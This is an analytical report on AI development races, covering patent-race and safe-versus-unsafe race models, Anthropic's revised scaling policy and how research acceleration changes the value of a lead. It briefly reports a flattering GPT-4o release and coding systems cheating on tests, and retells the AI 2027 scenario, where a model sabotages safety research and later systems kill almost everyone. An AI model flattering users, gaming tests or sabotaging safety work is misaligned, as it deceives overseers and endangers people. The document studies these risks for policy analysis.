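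When one firm has one stage left and the other has two, the leader has a 60 percent chance of finishing before the follower catches up. If the follower catches up, each firm is equally likely to win, so the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. This corresponds to a $q$ of 0.8 in the two-prize example, but here $q$ results from the firms' choices.

We can add an early prize to the last two stages of Vickers's race, so that the first firm to complete the earlier stage wins 1 and the first to finish wins 10. After subtracting research costs, being ahead rather than behind for the last stage is worth 5.4, so winning the earlier stage is worth 6.4. When the firms are level, each chooses an effort equal to two thirds of the value of winning the stage, so each starts with an effort of 4.3. If the leader stays ahead, its effort falls to 3.8 and the follower's to 2.5, so the race peaks early.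 But there is a 40 percent chance that the follower catches up, in which case both raise their effort to 6.7 and the race peaks late.

When luck matters less, competition shifts towards the start of the race. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race with no uncertainty about research. In their model, the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and when competition does affect its behaviour, the effect is limited to the first stage.

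A race without a fixed finish has no built-in early or late peak in effort. In Vickers's "tug of war", a firm wins by getting a certain number of stages ahead, so effort depends only on the gap between the firms and is highest whenever they are level. A firm three stages ahead has an eight in nine chance of completing the next stage first. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) show that the discouragement of falling behind often keeps rivals' combined spending below the full value of the prize, even if the contest could go on forever. Arbel and Tokson describe an AI competition without a finish line, which is closer to a tug of war than to a patent race.

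Whether a lead lasts can also depend on how firms compete for customers. Vickers modelled firms competing for a series of patents, each of which lowers the winner's production costs. If firms compete fiercely on price, the firm with lower costs wins every patent and becomes increasingly dominant. If competition is gentler and each improvement is modest, the firm that is behind can win the next patent and take the lead.

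People in experiments follow these theories only loosely. Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model in *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) and found that tied players invested more near the end, though this may only be because players generally invested more as they progressed. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap didn't turn the race into a near-monopoly. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, did find that average effort was highest among tied players. The evidence for the effect of being tied is therefore better than the evidence that players who fall behind give up.

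### How far away the prize is

*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2019) proposed a model in which companies choose directly between safe and unsafe development. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) developed the model in full. Fernández Domingos and Han later based their experiment on the same kind of race.

A safe company needs $W$ rounds to reach the prize $B$. An unsafe one moves $s$ times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions. The companies also share revenue of $b$ in each round, with more going to the faster one. As in the experiment, a company's chance of losing everything rises with how often it is unsafe, reaching $p_r$ if it is always unsafe. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Companies tend to imitate whoever earns more, so successful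 strategies spread.

The result depends mainly on how the prize per round, $B/W$, compares with the revenue per round. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and the revenue is 4 per round. If the prize is 100 rounds away, it is worth 100 per round and matters far more than the revenue, but at a million rounds away it is worth only 0.01 per round.

When the prize is near, revenue hardly matters. Two companies that behave alike split the prize, while an unsafe company beats a safe one and takes all of it. If a company meets each type once, being unsafe brings it one and a half prizes and being safe brings it half a prize. The unsafe company also gets there $s$ times as fast but keeps its winnings only with probability $1 - p_r$. Safety therefore spreads only if $0.5 > 1.5s(1-p_r)$, or

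$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe behaviour stops spreading only when the risk is above 78 percent. Yet all the companies would do better by being safe at any risk above $1 - 1/s$, where $s$ is the relative speed of unsafe companies, or 33 percent in this case. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour therefore spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. Copying the rival's last move doesn't prevent this, because an unsafe rival has already gained ground in the first round. The problem gets worse with more companies, because there is a greater chance that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

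When the prize is far away, an unsafe company risks many rounds of revenue to get slightly closer to it, so safe strategies win unless the risk of a setback and the chance of being caught are both low.

Han and colleagues call the race "early" when the prize is near and "late" when it is far off, so their "early" does not refer to the first of two prizes. Applied to AI, their model suggests that pressure could rise before transformative AI, ease if superintelligence still seemed distant, and rise again as it came closer. Transformative AI would also increase companies' revenue, giving them more to lose, so superintelligence would have to be nearer or more valuable to outweigh that potential loss.

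This application takes the model beyond what it directly describes, because the model compares short races with long ones rather than following one race as the finish approaches. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that reaching AGI would involve several contests on different timescales. It is also uncertain how well imitation describes real choices. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a similar model to their participants' behaviour, it fit best when success only weakly influenced which strategies spread.

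### When a disaster harms everyone

A firm that loses a patent race loses only what it spent, and the setback in Han and colleagues' main model hurts only the company that was unsafe. The two-prize example would change if a disaster could destroy both prizes for everyone, because a company that cut corners to win the early prize would also risk its chance of winning the late one.

Suppose a company can raise its chance of winning the current contest by 10 percentage points by taking fewer precautions, while its rival's behaviour stays the same. The table shows the highest added chance of disaster it would accept, if a disaster leaves it with nothing:

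| Company's position | Highest acceptable chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Early contest, level, $q$ = 0.5 | 2% |
| Early contest, level, $q$ = 0.9 | 14% |
| Late contest, level | 17% |
| Late contest, 90% likely to win | 10% |
| Late contest, 10% likely to win | 50% |

In the first row, for example, the company expects 0.5 from the early prize and 5 from the late one. Raising its chance of winning the early prize by ten percentage points adds only 0.1, so it will accept only a small risk of losing the 5.5 it already expects.

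The last row counts against the view that a lasting lead makes the late stage calm. A firm far behind in a patent race saves money by quitting, but a laggard in a race where disaster would hit everyone may gamble instead, like the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The figures assume that enmity is 1 and that a laggard can gain 10 points as easily as a leader. With lower enmity, a laggard would accept much less risk.

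Newer models include the risk of a disaster that would harm every competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical competitors whose knowledge of safety improves at a fixed rate. It therefore can't show how a laggard differs from a leader, or how a company would behave if its own research could make AI safer.

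### Unknown finish lines and the use of force

Firms in the patent races know how many steps or stages remain, but no AI company knows how far it is from superintelligence. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes a version of the Han model in which, as in the later rounds of the experiment, each round has the same chance of being the last. This version therefore can't produce a final sprint. Real competitors would keep revising their estimates of the distance left, and a breakthrough that made superintelligence seem near could set off a sprint even if superintelligence was still years away.

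A firm that is behind in a patent race can only keep going or quit. Vickers also studied a firm that mainly wants to stop its rival from winning, and found that this aim gives it a strategic advantage. But such a firm still has to stop its rival by racing, whereas a state could sabotage or attack a rival's AI projects. A lead large enough to make a company give up might make a state attack before the lead became permanent.

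## The case for a peak at the first transformative AI

The argument for an early peak has four premises. First, whoever builds the first transformative AI gains a large and lasting advantage. Second, competitors can't tell how close their rivals are. Third, safety methods and rules are at their least developed. Fourth, once someone has built the system, everyone knows how the competitors rank, so competition eases. The first three are reasons to expect strong pressure early on, but that pressure could keep rising, so the case for a peak depends on the fourth.

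### What the first system is worth

Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor quoted by Kreps and colleagues, expects AI to bring winner-take-all economics and concentrate wealth to an unprecedented degree in a few American and Chinese companies. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND raise the possibility of a similar military advantage, in which AGI could suddenly yield "wonder weapons" that greatly favor whoever gets them first. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, doubts this because a country with nuclear weapons would remain too dangerous to invade.

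The commercial gain from being first depends on how long the company has the market to itself. Suppose a transformative system earns its owner an extra $2 billion a month until a rival has one too. If rivals need four years to catch up, being first is worth $96 billion. If they need four months, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1, it is worth $8 billion. That may still be enough to start a race, but the next improvement would offer a similar gain, so companies would have no particular reason to race hardest for the first transformative system.

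Theft could shorten the lead further. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, cites RAND researchers' finding that leading companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state hackers. He expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power.

Being first is worth more than a few months of sales if an early lead carries over to superintelligence, as in the two-prize example. But anyone who expects an early peak then has to explain why competition for superintelligence would be less intense once it is within reach.

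### Uncertainty about rivals

In a chapter published in September 2025, Sarah Kreps gives the fullest argument that the time before AGI is dangerous. She argues that the ambiguous period before AGI is the most dangerous, more so than its arrival, because states miscalculate when they are uncertain about each other, not simply when they are powerful.

The argument starts from the security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis described it. A state builds weapons to protect itself. Its rival can't tell whether they are for defence or attack, assumes the worst and builds more of its own, which alarms the first state. Each may eventually decide that striking now is safer than facing a stronger enemy later. Kreps's example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

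AI makes the dilemma worse because progress is harder to observe. Satellites can photograph missiles, but progress in AI consists largely of datasets, private code and work inside computing clusters. Companies also do most of the leading research and may cause an escalation that no government intended.

Kreps thinks AGI could reduce the uncertainty. Governments could use it to simulate the effects of sanctions or a blockade and to see how a rival might interpret a military move. If rival governments used shared methods for testing scenarios, they might expect roughly the same consequences, even without trusting each other. A quick, visible move to AGI would then be safer than a slow, secretive one.

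Kreps's argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is moderate transparency, meaning that governments and rival companies can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but not the code. The second is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, with some AGI-like systems arriving sooner. A long wait gives states many chances to misjudge each other. Brundage, writing in the same volume, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short and, by Kreps's reasoning, less dangerous.

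The assumption of transparency is harder to accept. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might see secrecy as a first-mover advantage. She also considers a scenario in which states secretly build a patchwork of unreliable "almost-AGIs". She proposes verifying progress through computing and energy use, but states racing hard may be the least willing to allow that.

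The nuclear comparison also gives reason to doubt an early peak. The crises Kreps lists came after the United States built the bomb in 1945. Brundage points out that the superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after years of developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction, and that they set up a hotline only after the Cuban crisis. Governments might need similar time to learn after AGI, when the technology could be changing from month to month.

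Even if Kreps is right about stability between states, two governments could stumble into war over AI without either having skipped a safety test. Her chapter therefore supports an early peak in danger more directly than an early peak in race intensity. The two are indirectly connected, since a government that assumes the worst about its rival will probably hurry, but Kreps recommends moving quickly and doesn't treat haste as the main problem.

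Whether uncertainty makes competitors cut corners depends on how hostile they are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, keeping capabilities private could make a race safer at maximum enmity but more dangerous at moderate enmity. The premise that uncertainty encourages corner-cutting therefore fits commercial rivals better than bitter enemies. But companies know more about each other than the premise suggests. Brundage notes that competitors already make informed estimates of each other's computing power, although they know less about how efficiently a rival uses it.

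### Undeveloped safety methods and rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original version set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need on reaching each one. In a post about the third version, Anthropic (2026) admits that it often couldn't tell from its own safety tests whether a model had crossed a threshold.

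Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk of someone using them to make a weapon is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

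Uncertain evidence of danger supports the early-peak view because it makes safety easier to give up. A company that wants to launch can say that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous, and a regulator has little evidence to the contrary. Few rules would stop the company either. Anthropic complains that governments have moved slowly and that safety has made little progress at the US federal level.

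The need for safety may grow faster than the methods for achieving it, which would weaken this premise. Anthropic introduced its current safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but thinks the ones it once planned for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. RAND's highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible", according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites.

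Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI in 2016 and later joined Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company's leaders see a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. If he is right, the safety tax will be much higher for later systems than it has been so far, and a company tempted to skip a few weeks of testing today would be tempted to skip years of security work.

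### Whether the contest slackens afterwards

Patent-race models give the fourth premise some support, since a firm that falls far enough behind may quit and let the leader slow down. Anthropic also promises to slow down under certain conditions in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it would delay development and release until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

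A leading developer has said in advance that it would use a clear lead to work on safety instead of only to get further ahead. The promise applies to highly capable models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields such as AI, where fast progress could upset the global balance of power. The push to superintelligence begins at roughly that level of capability.

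But the promise lapses as soon as Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant. Even if it knew for certain that it was six weeks ahead, it could carry on at full speed. Knowing that it is first doesn't make a leader slow down unless the gap is wide. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether it has such a lead.

The pledge for followers is weaker. If Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, it promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a comparable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case for safety. It would then match their precautions. A single competitor that can't make that case releases Anthropic from the promise. Nothing forces a follower out of the race the way a patent would, and a follower that is a few months behind may expect to catch up. The fourth premise holds only if the first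 system arrives well ahead of the second, and DeepSeek's four-month delay doesn't suggest that it will.

### Evidence of pressure today

The evidence that companies are already cutting corners is stronger than the evidence that they will stop. Brundage observes that outside testers in 2025 typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing could explain part of the change, but he argues that companies should then be fixing more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely available coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, reportedly cheated on programming problems.

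This inference is reasonable but not decisive. More capable models can fail in new ways, and more users will find more of the failures, so problems could have become more visible even if testing had improved. Brundage's other evidence is harder to dismiss. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a safety policy stating that the company might relax its safeguards if others did, so they evidently expected competition to affect how careful they could be.

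None of this shows that the pressure peaks early. Brundage expects cutting corners to do more harm as AI moves from consumer products into national security, where militaries will find the consequences of delay and extra caution "intolerable". He lists wars that automated systems escalate before people can intervene, attacks meant to stop a rival's AI programme, terrorism with AI-designed weapons, and loss of control over an advanced system. Shorter testing between 2023 and 2025 could reflect pressure that will peak early or keep rising for much longer, and Brundage's forecast fits the longer rise better.

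A large survey has the same limitation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance that they would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6 percent if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. These ratings show that the experts already consider competition dangerous, but a single five-year estimate can't show whether the pressure will be greatest early in that period, late in it or afterwards.

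### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most prominent recent case is Anthropic's policy change of 24 February 2026. Its earlier policy implied that it would stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptably low. The new policy separates the safety measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

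Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research. Anthropic also blames ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone.

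Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives competition a smaller role and describes the change mainly as a correction of design flaws. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, which put pressure on its own risk assessments. He also thinks it was a mistake to expect a moment when the danger would be obvious to governments but companies would not yet have imposed serious risks. He still opposes slowing down while others don't, at least as a standing commitment, so even on his account competition limits how much safety the company will promise.

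The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how its escape clause changed. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Under the third version, Anthropic starts from a lower level of safety and promises to raise it only if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same. Anthropic therefore loosened its commitments in steps as AI became more capable, but it hasn't lowered any protections already in place.

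Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcome its new commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Their main worry about other companies is that these companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

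Other critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits the company with announcing the change before it had to break its word, but argues that the reversal makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. He fears that pointing to a worse competitor will become an excuse for almost anything. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. In November 2026 Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl and many others signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length, but the pledges did become weaker.

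The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some of the companies make their promises depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views matter more for the reviewers' grades than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check against the published policies.

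Anthropic's decision slightly favours the late-peak view. The company says the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while others raced on, "has not yet arisen". It kept the safeguards that current models need but dropped its promises about safeguards for future models, because it expected those promises to become far more burdensome. If it had thought the pressure was about to ease, it would have had less reason to drop them.

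### If there is no single arrival

The hardest objection to the early-peak view is that there may be no first arrival to race for. Competitors follow each other within months, and though later measurements of the gaps vary, few exceed a year. Capability also grows gradually and unevenly, so a company might be first to automate programming and third to automate laboratory work. It would be hard to say which achievement made AI transformative, and even harder to identify a point at which everyone knew who had won.

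Anthropic's experience with its thresholds is good evidence for the objection. The company wrote the definitions and had full access to its own models, but it still couldn't tell when they had crossed some of the thresholds. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer rule out a serious risk from chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Rivals with less information would find it even harder to say who had crossed a threshold first.

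The threshold for AI research has also become harder to pinpoint. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to ask whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It now asks whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A developer could approach that speed over many months and realize only afterwards that it had crossed the threshold.

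Defenders of an early peak can reply that competitors only have to believe a threshold exists, much as the Americans raced because they believed Khrushchev's boasts. Karl Mueller argues more generally, in another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. An executive who believes the first company to reach AGI will own the market may skip tests to get there, even if the market turns out to have room for five companies.

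This reply defends the first premise better than the fourth. A false belief can start a race, but the race will slacken only if competitors believe it is over. They may never agree on that, since they already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, but Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it did so to let safety and security measures catch up, not because anyone had won.

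Competitors can also change which milestone they are racing toward. If a company reaches what it calls AGI and its rivals do the same four months later, it may conclude that the decisive threshold was superintelligence all along, and so still have a reason to hurry.

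## How AI-accelerated research changes the value of a lead

If research continues at about its old speed, a company that comes second to transformative AI can hope to catch up within months, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model. But if the leader's AI systems do most of its research, the leader could make what used to be years of progress in those months. The view that race intensity peaks during the push to superintelligence rests partly on this possibility and partly on what states fear from a rival that far ahead.

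### Calendar leads and capability leads

Suppose two developers follow the same path and the leader is three months ahead. The follower will reach the leader's present position in three months, however fast research is going. What depends on the speed is how far the leader gets in the meantime:

| Research speed | Three-month lead in old-rate progress | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
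|---|---|---|
| Old speed | 3 months | 1.2 |
| 4 times as fast | 12 months | 2 |
| 10 times as fast | 30 months | 5.7 |

The last column assumes that capability doubled once a year at the old speed. The multiple is $2^{L/D}$, where $L$ is the lead and $D$ is capability's doubling time. At ten times the old speed, $D$ is 1.2 months, so a three-month lead is worth 2.5 doublings. These multiples are less reliable than they look because there is no agreed scale for AI ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that the same progress can be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another. The middle column is easier to interpret.

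The gap takes time to widen. Suppose the leader is 3 months ahead when it acquires AI that makes its research ten times as fast, while the follower keeps working at the old speed. Measured in months of progress at the old speed, the gap grows from 3 to 12 after one month, 21 after two and 30 after three. By then the follower has the same AI, so the gap stops growing.

Faster research also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about half of recent progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If AI makes algorithmic research ten times as fast but chips arrive at the usual rate, overall progress is only about five times as fast, and a three-month lead is worth 15 months instead of 30. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute, estimated in March 2025 that AI would most likely fit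 three years of progress into one, but possibly as many as ten, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. At three years of progress per year, a three-month lead is worth nine months.

Faster research gives a leader that wants to pause no extra time. If it stops completely, a follower on the same path still catches up in three months, as it would have at the old speed. But at ten times the old speed, a one-month pause gives up ten months of old-rate progress instead of one, so every safety test looks like a bigger sacrifice.

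The pause might also achieve more, depending on how much AI speeds up safety research. If safety research also becomes ten times as fast, three months allow 30 months of work at the old rate. If it only doubles in speed, three months allow six months of such work, and the system is 30 months more advanced. Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them.

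The follower has a stronger reason to hurry. In the tenfold example, it falls another nine months of progress behind every month until it gets the faster AI. If skipping tests gets it that AI one month sooner, it ends up 20 months behind instead of 30. Before AI sped up research, the same haste would have saved it only one month of progress. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI-run research as "a powerful lure for states seeking to overtake their rivals", despite its dangers.

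In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful because it lets the leader do more of the safety work before a rival catches up. When AI accelerates research, a three-month lead becomes a larger lead in capability, but it still leaves only three months for safety work. Acceleration mainly makes coming second worse, which has much the same effect as higher enmity. It makes the race safer only if safety research speeds up enough to shorten the remaining safety work.

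### How fast and how far research could accelerate

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three ways AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, or running the robots and factories that make more chips. They expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and companies can generate the training data themselves. Software also has the shortest delays. Training a new leading model takes about three months, while producing a new kind of chip in large numbers takes many months and building a chip factory takes years.

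Progress would speed up when AI replaced human researchers, but it might then slow down again. It would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research input more than doubled output. For software, Davidson and colleagues use a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, rising to 75 percent with chip design included and 90 percent with chip production as well. These rough figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

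After a single speed-up, the capability gap between leader and follower grows to a new level and stays there, as in the table. If progress keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing. Ord describes a simple model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI's first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. On a smooth version of this curve, a leader three months ahead is 1.25 times as capable as its follower a year before the end, twice as capable three months before it, and four times as capable one month before it.

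Ord doubts that any real process could follow this curve to its end. Each round of self-improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so growth can be extremely fast but never infinite. A system might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

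Another way to measure a lead is to count generations. A follower three months behind is one generation behind if a generation takes three months, and more than six behind if AI cuts that time to two weeks. But the shortest possible generation time limits how large the gap can become.

Ord expects growth to be exponential while people do the research, accelerate as AI takes over, and settle into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, before eventually leveling off near a ceiling. If a follower stays three months behind, the gap is modest at first, widens as AI takes over, stays wide while automated research continues, and closes as both developers approach the ceiling. The pressure from a short lead would then be greatest in the middle of the push to superintelligence and ease before its end. This assumes that both developers reach the same ceiling, but Ord leaves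 open whether every intelligence explosion would end at the same level.

The kind of explosion also affects who leads it. If better software is enough, Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely happen in the United States, because most AI chips and leading developers are there. Power could even end up with one company if it pulled far enough ahead. If continued progress needs vast numbers of new factories, industrial countries such as China have a better chance. They also find it plausible that a rapid software explosion could stall, with slower, hardware-driven growth following years later. An American software lead might then shrink during the lull, and competition could intensify twice.

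### What shrinks a lead

In practice, followers learn from published papers, employees who change jobs and the leader's products, though the analysis so far has assumed that they learn nothing from the leader. Amodei thinks a leading company can spread good safety practices, but he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

Automated research could make some of this copying harder. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so a company can prevent it by keeping its best model for internal research. Hiring a rival's employee may also be less useful once AI systems produce most of the ideas. But a company that doesn't sell its best model earns less from it and learns less from its users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) names training directly on user feedback as a possible way for closed laboratories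 to pull ahead of developers that give their models away.

Stealing a model becomes more valuable as rivals find it harder to imitate. A stolen model used to be useful mainly as a product, but one that can do research also helps the thief develop better models. In *AI 2027*, stealing an early model would make China's algorithmic research almost 50 percent faster. But a thief still needs chips. After Chinese spies steal a later model in the story, China progresses at half the American leader's pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

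Scarce computing power can slow the leader too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the sceptics' argument that research labour and computing power complement each other, because each idea must eventually be tested in an experiment that uses a lot of computing power. Adding researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same chips. *AI 2027* allows for this. Its leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before.

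If the number of experiments a lab can run limits its progress, having more chips matters more and a head start in AI research is worth less. A follower that catches up in software could still fall further behind every month because it runs fewer experiments. A leader has the best chance of turning a head start of a few months into a lasting lead if it also has more chips, its models are hard to steal, and it is far from any limit on further progress.

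Diminishing returns could make a lead short-lived. *AI 2027* calculates that if human researchers would run out of improvements after five to ten years, AI that speeds up research a hundredfold would run out after 18 to 37 days. A leader three months ahead would then make all the available improvements in about five weeks and stop improving until the follower caught up. The gap would be enormous but brief, and it would matter only if the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

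A lead in AI models may also translate poorly into power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances also matter. This objection is strongest for leads of today's size and weaker for a lead worth several years of progress, although factories would still have to build any new designs.

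### A scenario with a two-month lead

*AI 2027* shows how these forces might combine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's second major model in February 2027, and by August the gap is two months.

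Because research is accelerating, a two-month lag is a large one by then. DeepCent's AI makes its algorithmic research ten times as fast as people could manage alone, a level OpenBrain reached in June. OpenBrain's AI now makes its research 25 times as fast. OpenBrain also has about twice as much computing power, and new American export controls make the gap more likely to grow than to shrink.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Its performance on some safety research improves when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been deliberately sabotaging the work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to an older model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In one of the story's two endings, they keep using Agent-4, and the AI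 systems that follow eventually kill almost everyone.

They continue partly because a rival, DeepCent, is close behind, but the *AI 2027* summary adds that the people making the decision would lose a lot of power if research slowed. Stronger evidence might also have led them to stop despite DeepCent.

In the other ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which could make research 70 times as fast, and builds a more transparent model that makes it only 20 times as fast. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead. It regains the lead because the US government makes five other American companies sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. By February OpenBrain's AI makes research 200 times as fast and DeepCent's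 150 times.

In this ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead by slowing down, then regains the lead through its computing power. Meanwhile, the pressure shifts to DeepCent, the follower, which suspects that its own model is as untrustworthy as Agent-4 was but can't slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese leadership succumbs to wishful thinking and tells DeepCent to use a quick safety method that hardly affects performance. So a lead large enough to make OpenBrain careful doesn't make every developer in the race careful.

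The scenario is a forecast written as a story, so it can show only that a two-month lead might produce this behaviour. Even when its authors published it, they considered 2027 only the most likely single year for these events, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. They also thought progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than in the story.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are one month behind. DeepCent starts more than six months behind. None of the American companies wants to slow down, because it would lose to the other two. After a flaw introduced by its AI kills four hospital patients, NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4 to 9 percent. It still can't rule out that its next model is hiding the same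 kind of misbehaviour, but it uses the model internally because OpenBrain's lead is growing. Elaris avoids a more efficient method of reasoning that people can't read, and its research falls further behind.

Close rivals later make it easier to stop the leader. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and when tests suggest that Agent-4 is probably untrustworthy, the US government shuts it down and moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. Without a capable alternative, the shutdown would have halted much of the American effort. The United States still loses its lead over China as a result, partly because DeepCent has secretly received a copy of Agent-4. In this variant, safety is also slightly easier to achieve and the government is more competent, so the close competition doesn't fully explain the shutdown.

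### Gaps in late 2026

AI developers don't publish how far ahead they are. The best public evidence comes from comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a larger gap in hacking and other cyber skills, where the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. On its general capability index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

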